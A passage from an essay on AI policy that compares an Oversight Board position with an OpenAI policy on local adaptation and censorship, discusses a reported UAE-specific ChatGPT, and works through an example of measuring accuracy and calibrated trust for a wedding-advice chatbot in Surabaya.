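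The Oversight Board would use international human rights law to set the limit, and that law gives political criticism especially strong protection. The Board wants AI companies to publish their policies for handling government demands that conflict with that law, and to disclose how they respond to the demands they receive. It also wants companies to tell users clearly when a restriction has affected an answer and which country the restriction comes from.

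OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) allows local adaptation to change ChatGPT's language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". When the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI also rules out uses such as persecution and mass surveillance, regardless of country.

Outsiders can check OpenAI's rule fairly easily by comparing the facts in two versions of an answer. The rule gives less guidance on personal advice, because whether a woman should marry against her father's wishes isn't a question of tone or fact. Human rights law is more useful there, since it gives adults the right to marry and requires their consent. But some governments have never ratified the main treaties, and the treaties don't cover most everyday manners. A chatbot can usually follow local custom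 on manners without harming anyone.

The two approaches also differ on censorship laws. The Board expects companies to look for ways to honour human rights even when local law conflicts with them. OpenAI promises to tell users that something is missing, which is more honest than a silent omission but still leaves them without the information.

A version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates could test these limits. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI was developing it with G42 for the Emirati government. One person who had worked on the project said the Emirates hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI's promises about facts and omissions were for products it offers directly to consumers, so they may not cover a government's own version. Officials might well trust that version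 more than the ordinary one for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

### What a company could responsibly claim

A company that wants to connect inclusion with trust should name the group it served, the task it tested and the improvement it measured, and report whether trust changed along with accuracy. For example, it could add local prices and marriage-registration rules to a chatbot, then test the old and new versions with couples in Surabaya.

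| Out of 100 answers | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 80 |
| Right and accepted | 45 | 64 |
| Wrong and accepted | 20 | 7 |

The couples now accept 71 answers instead of 65, but far fewer of the accepted answers are wrong. They have also become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They used to accept 75% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, a difference of 25 points. With the new version they accept 80% and 35%, a difference of 45 points.

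With these results, the company could say that its chatbot answers questions about weddings in Surabaya more accurately, and that couples there rely on it more when it is right and less when it is wrong. The results would not support the same claims about couples in Papua or about medical questions. People who know Surabaya would have to check the answers, and the company should give separate figures for the couples it serves worst, perhaps those who speak Madurese at home. It should also state whether the wedding planners who supplied the prices agreed to have them used and can withdraw them.

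The new version would be worth having even if it didn't increase trust. If the couples kept accepting 65 of every 100 answers and chose them no better than at random, 52 of those would be right, compared with 45 before.
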